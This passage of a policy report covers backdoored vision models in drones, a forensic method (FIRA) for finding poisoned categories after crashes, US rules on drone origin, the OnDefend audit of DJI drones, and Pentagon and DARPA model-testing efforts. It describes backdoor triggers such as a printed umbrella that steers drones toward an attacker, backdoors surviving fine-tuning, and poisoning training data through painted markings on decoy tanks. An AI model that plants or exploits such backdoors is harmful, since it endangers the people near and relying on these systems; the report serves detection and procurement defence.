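The partial copy preserves the attack only weakly. In one set of landing tests, the trigger worked 82% of the time in the full poisoned model, but only 14% in a copy updated with 140 neuron groups and 24% with 320. In the landing missions overall, FIRA found only 55% of the poisoned categories. In one of its two failures, a landing crash, it found two poisoned categories but missed the one that had caused the crash. In the other, a drone lost its target. FIRA found the backdoor at the lowest and highest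 data rates but missed it at the middle one, apparently because the extra neuron groups behaved normally and hid the signs of poisoning.

The study also did not measure how often FIRA would blame a clean model for a crash caused by wind or a broken motor, which investigators need to know. A poisoned model caused all 48 crashes behind the 95.8% figure, so a method that always blamed the model would have correctly held it responsible every time.

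FIRA assumes a secure radio link, an untampered ground station and no malicious code on the drone. An attacker who could change the messages might also be able to change the conclusion. All the crashes took place in simulation with a small convolutional network, and the method has not yet been tried on transformers like the landing drone's. The scan used ABS, which missed the BadBone backdoors. A different scanner could replace ABS, but it would still be scanning only a partial copy.

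Even so, FIRA provides an approximate record of the network that was running when the drone crashed, which no test before take-off can supply. As with any retraining, changing the weights restarts the count of clean landings, and the error bound, the proofs and the maker's signature apply only to the old network.

A delivery company can avoid most of this by letting its drones collect images in flight but not learn from them. Engineers can check the images, retrain the network on the ground and repeat the tests before releasing a new version. If the network must learn in flight, the monitor should stay fixed. A fixed height check and geofence work the same way after every update, so the maker's tests of them remain valid even when an update invalidates its tests of the network.

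## Buying drones for government: rules on origin and rules on models

A drone's maker can test each version of its network before release, but a government that buys the finished drone usually doesn't get the training records or control over later updates. The United States has responded mainly by restricting where drones come from.

### The ban on new foreign drones

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve devices that use radio, including drones, before companies can sell them in the United States. On December 22, 2025, it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, which names equipment the government considers an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list can't get approval, so companies can't import or sell them. The same entry covers communications and video equipment from the Chinese makers DJI and Autel, which Congress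 had singled out a year earlier.

Models that already had approval could generally stay on sale. But DJI says in *Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the FCC set aside recent approvals for 14 of its products, five of them drones. DJI expects to lose $700 million in 2026 as a result, and another $860 million because it can't launch 25 new models in the United States.

By law, the FCC must list equipment once the security agencies find that it poses an unacceptable risk. A group of agencies convened by the White House had sent it such a finding the day before, and the FCC did not examine any drones itself. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces the agencies' reasoning. They feared that a foreign government could force a manufacturer to hand over video and location data, or to disable drones or change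 their behaviour through a software update. They also argued that the United States must be able to build drones in wartime without foreign parts, which would be a reason for a ban even if every foreign drone were secure.

The ban remains in force, but DJI asked the FCC to reconsider it in January 2026 and challenged it in a federal appeals court in February. The FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the lawsuit is premature because the agency has not yet ruled on DJI's request and its commissioners have not reviewed the staff's decision. DJI replies that the FCC could then avoid the courts forever by never ruling. *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban* (Cole, 2026) reported on November 17 that the Pentagon has since opposed both companies' requests for reconsideration.

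DJI is also challenging its inclusion on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, which bars the Defense Department from contracting with it. Godoy and Freifeld (2026) report in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* that in August 2026 an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case because the lower court had relied only on unclassified evidence. Winning that case would not remove DJI from the FCC's list.

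The American Security Drone Act already applies to federal purchases. Contractors may not deliver drones from listed foreign entities, operate them in federal work or buy them with federal money, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*.

Drones on a Pentagon list of vetted models are exempt from the FCC's ban until January 2028, as are those that meet the federal "Buy American" standard. Other foreign makers can apply for conditional approval if they plan to move production to the United States. On October 30, 2026, the FCC exempted nine foreign-made devices this way, including drones, robots and power inverters. The devices can lose the exemption if their makers don't carry out those plans. National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters* describes this as an industrial-policy bargain, although the exemptions also depend on continued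 security vetting.

### What OnDefend tested

The best evidence in DJI's defence is *DJI Security Assessment* (2026), an audit by the American security firm OnDefend that DJI authorised and later published. Between October 2025 and March 2026, OnDefend tested two units each of the Air 3S, a consumer drone, and the Matrice 4E, a model for businesses. It bought the consumer units without telling DJI and took the others from a dealer's existing stock, so DJI is unlikely to have prepared special samples. OnDefend found no critical, high-risk or medium-risk problems, but it listed ten low-risk findings and 13 observations, meaning behaviours too minor to count as vulnerabilities.

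OnDefend recorded network traffic before, during and after flights, tried to take over the controllers, and searched the apps for weaknesses. It also scanned for hidden radio signals and took the drones apart to inspect their circuit boards. It found no data leaving the United States, though some connections went to American servers associated with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. A privacy setting stopped the flight app from sending user data over the internet, but the controller's operating system could still connect to it. DJI's drones shared a default Wi-Fi password, a flaw the company fixed.

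OnDefend reports no evidence of hidden backdoors, but it uses "backdoor" to mean a hidden way into the device, such as a secret radio link, not behaviour trained into a neural network.

The audit's stated scope lists drones, controllers, apps, circuit boards and radio signals, but not learned models. None of the published test methods involves showing images to the networks that avoid obstacles or follow people, or checking their weights for a trigger. A drone that follows a printed umbrella towards an attacker, as two other DJI drone models did, could therefore pass every test OnDefend describes.

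This is not a fault in OnDefend's work. The firm set out to learn whether the drones sent data abroad, allowed unauthorised access or had other cybersecurity weaknesses, and its results are good evidence on those points for the versions it tested. They are weaker evidence about other DJI products. The Horst Görtz Institute's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* describes earlier research that found serious flaws in several drone models. Some of these flaws could let an attacker bring a drone down in flight. DJI fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them.

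DJI says that, as far as it knows, no national security agency has specifically investigated its products. It also points out that the agencies' finding neither names DJI nor analyses any of its drones. This is a fair criticism of the public case against DJI. The government may have a stronger case that outsiders can't judge, since DroneLife reports that the Defense Department relied partly on classified intelligence and that Congress received a classified annex in April 2026.

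The agencies also worry about what a manufacturer might do in future under pressure from its government, and an audit of today's software can't predict that. OnDefend acknowledges that its results cover only the period of testing and recommends a full test of every new hardware and firmware version. The FCC's *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology Co* (2026) invited public comments on the audit until August 28, 2026.

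### An American drone with an unknown backbone

A rule on origin limits which governments have power over the manufacturer. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the product and report any way in they find. A check of the model measures how the network responds to images, including ones an attacker has altered. A drone can do well on one of these and badly on another.

| Problem | Rule on origin | Penetration test | Check of the model |
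|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government orders a harmful update next year | Lowers the risk | Can't foresee it | Can't foresee it |
| The flight app leaks video | Little help | Can find it | No help |
| The network overlooks people in snow | No help | No help | Can find it |
| A backbone downloaded by an American maker has a backdoor | Little help | No help | May find it |

Suppose a company in Ohio builds the landing drone from American motors, radios and cameras, then fine-tunes a backbone whose publisher never disclosed the training images. To meet the Buy American standard, a product generally has to be made in the United States, with domestic parts making up more than 65% of the cost of its components. A backbone downloaded for free adds nothing to that cost, so the drone could qualify. It could also pass a penetration test like OnDefend's. If the backbone has a backdoor that survived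 fine-tuning, that backdoor is as dangerous in this drone as it would be in a Chinese one.

The FCC's ban might conceivably cover the backbone, because the agencies' definition of critical components includes navigation systems, sensors and cameras, along with "any associated software". But the definition doesn't mention neural networks or specify where weights count as produced. If a French laboratory trained the backbone on rented American computers with photographs of German streets, and an engineer in Ohio then fine-tuned it, the weights have no obvious country of origin.

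A rule that took effect in October 2026 extends the restrictions to some hardware inside new devices, such as camera processing boards made by companies on the Covered List. According to Mondaq, the FCC has also asked for comments on restricting software that those companies supply. Such a rule could cover a vision model from DJI, but not one that an unknown developer posted on Hugging Face.

Even if the government could establish where a backbone came from, its origin would be weak evidence of how it behaves. For example, a Chinese university could publish a clean backbone, while an American contractor could poison a data set. Origin still matters because a hostile government could order a laboratory to plant a backdoor, and no scanner can reliably rule one out. A military buyer therefore has good reason to avoid backbones from such a country, as long as it doesn't assume that those from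 other countries are safe.

Restrictions on origin can also make a useful safeguard harder to buy. In August 2026 the FCC asked for comments on ending imports of some drones and components that it had already approved, as Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026) explains. One proposal covers foreign equipment that the FCC would class as "military-grade", including anything capable of lidar. The delivery drone's independent height check uses lidar, so a maker that buys its lidar from a foreign supplier might have to find another supplier or redesign the check.

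Federal advice to drone users also contains little about models. *UAS Cybersecurity*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends finding out where a drone was made and which laws its manufacturer must obey. It also covers software installation, passwords and stored data, but gives no advice on checking the neural networks that interpret the camera images.

### What US defence rules require of the model

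The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, addresses how a system behaves. The January 2023 version requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and tests under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

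The requirement to consider an adaptive enemy is particularly useful for a drone built on a downloaded backbone, because it gives testers a reason to try printed patterns and planted triggers as well as bad weather. But the directive doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or require the training history of every pretrained component. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a landing drone that the army bought to carry medical supplies.

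The directive binds the Pentagon, so a supplier has to provide particular test results or records only if its contract requires them. A military buyer could, for example, require the exact model file that the drone will run, results from tests on the drone's own computer, and permission to stage attacks on the system. Signatures and a bill of materials would help the buyer confirm that it had tested the right file.

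Congress has started to address the security of models more directly. Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for AI that covers threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 requires it to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to bring that framework into its procurement rules. Both sections place duties on the Pentagon, so a supplier has to meet the resulting requirements only once they appear in a procurement rule or its own contract.

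Other measures are advice or plans. ExecutiveGov describes a 2025 information sheet in which CISA and its partners recommend checking the provenance and quality of data to guard against poisoning. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a statement of policy, so a drone company doesn't break the law by falling short of it, although ExecutiveGov says the plan "mandates" secure and robust AI for national security.

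DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is working on how to test finished systems. Its SABER programme, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, aims to create a team that attacks AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles as an enemy might. The team is meant to combine physical changes to a scene with cyberattacks, electronic interference and attacks on the model itself. For example, a printed pattern that seems harmless on its own might work as an attack when jamming has disabled another sensor. SABER goes further than TrojAI, in which teams mostly looked for backdoors in individual models.

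SABER, a research programme, could show buyers how often realistic attacks succeed against a system as it will be used, and whether the operators notice. It imposes no duties on suppliers, and a drone that withstands its attacks could still have a backdoor.

### Verification in wartime

The EU's AI Act exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and defence policy has its own legal arrangements. The Act's recitals also describe international law as the more suitable framework for lethal force and other military uses. The exemption does not cover a fire service's use of a drone, even if the company sells the same drone to an army.

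War makes testing harder, even for an army that wants to do it. Breaking Defense reports that engineers retrain free public models on classified battle footage for use in Ukrainian drones. Anyone can examine the original models, but an outside laboratory can't easily repeat the training without the footage. There is good reason to keep the footage secret, because it could show an enemy what the drones recognise and what they miss.

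Frequent updates leave little time to test each model. Suppose engineers release a new model every two weeks and can make 150 test flights before the next release. If all 150 succeed, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of 2% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 flights without a failure, or 40 weeks at that pace, and by then the engineers would have replaced the model about 20 times. They could test each version on the same old images, but those might not include the enemy's latest camouflage.

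An enemy can also influence the training data without breaking into any computer. ExecutiveGov cites an example from West Point's Modern War Institute, in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in the images used to train a targeting system. Suppose an army paints a mark on its decoy tanks but not on its real ones. The other side's analysts label every image correctly, so checking the labels would not expose the manipulation. Their network learns to classify tanks with the mark as decoys. The army then paints the mark on its real tanks so that the network will classify them as decoys too.

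Combat provides feedback that peacetime tests can't, since crews quickly learn when a new model performs badly. But the record is incomplete, because a drone that never returns may have misidentified its target, lost its radio link or been shot down, and its operators often can't tell which. Many of the model's failures may therefore occur on the missions that leave the least evidence.

Urgency can still justify accepting a model with weaker evidence behind it. If soldiers are dying because jamming cuts the link to their drones, waiting 40 weeks for better evidence also leads to deaths. A one-way drone over a battlefield poses a different risk from a delivery drone over a neighbourhood, especially if a person still chooses the target. Commanders can limit the risk by restricting where the drone may fly, making sure a person can abort the attack, and testing each update on a few aircraft first.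 The maker would still have to test the model again for the new conditions before it was suitable for civilian work.
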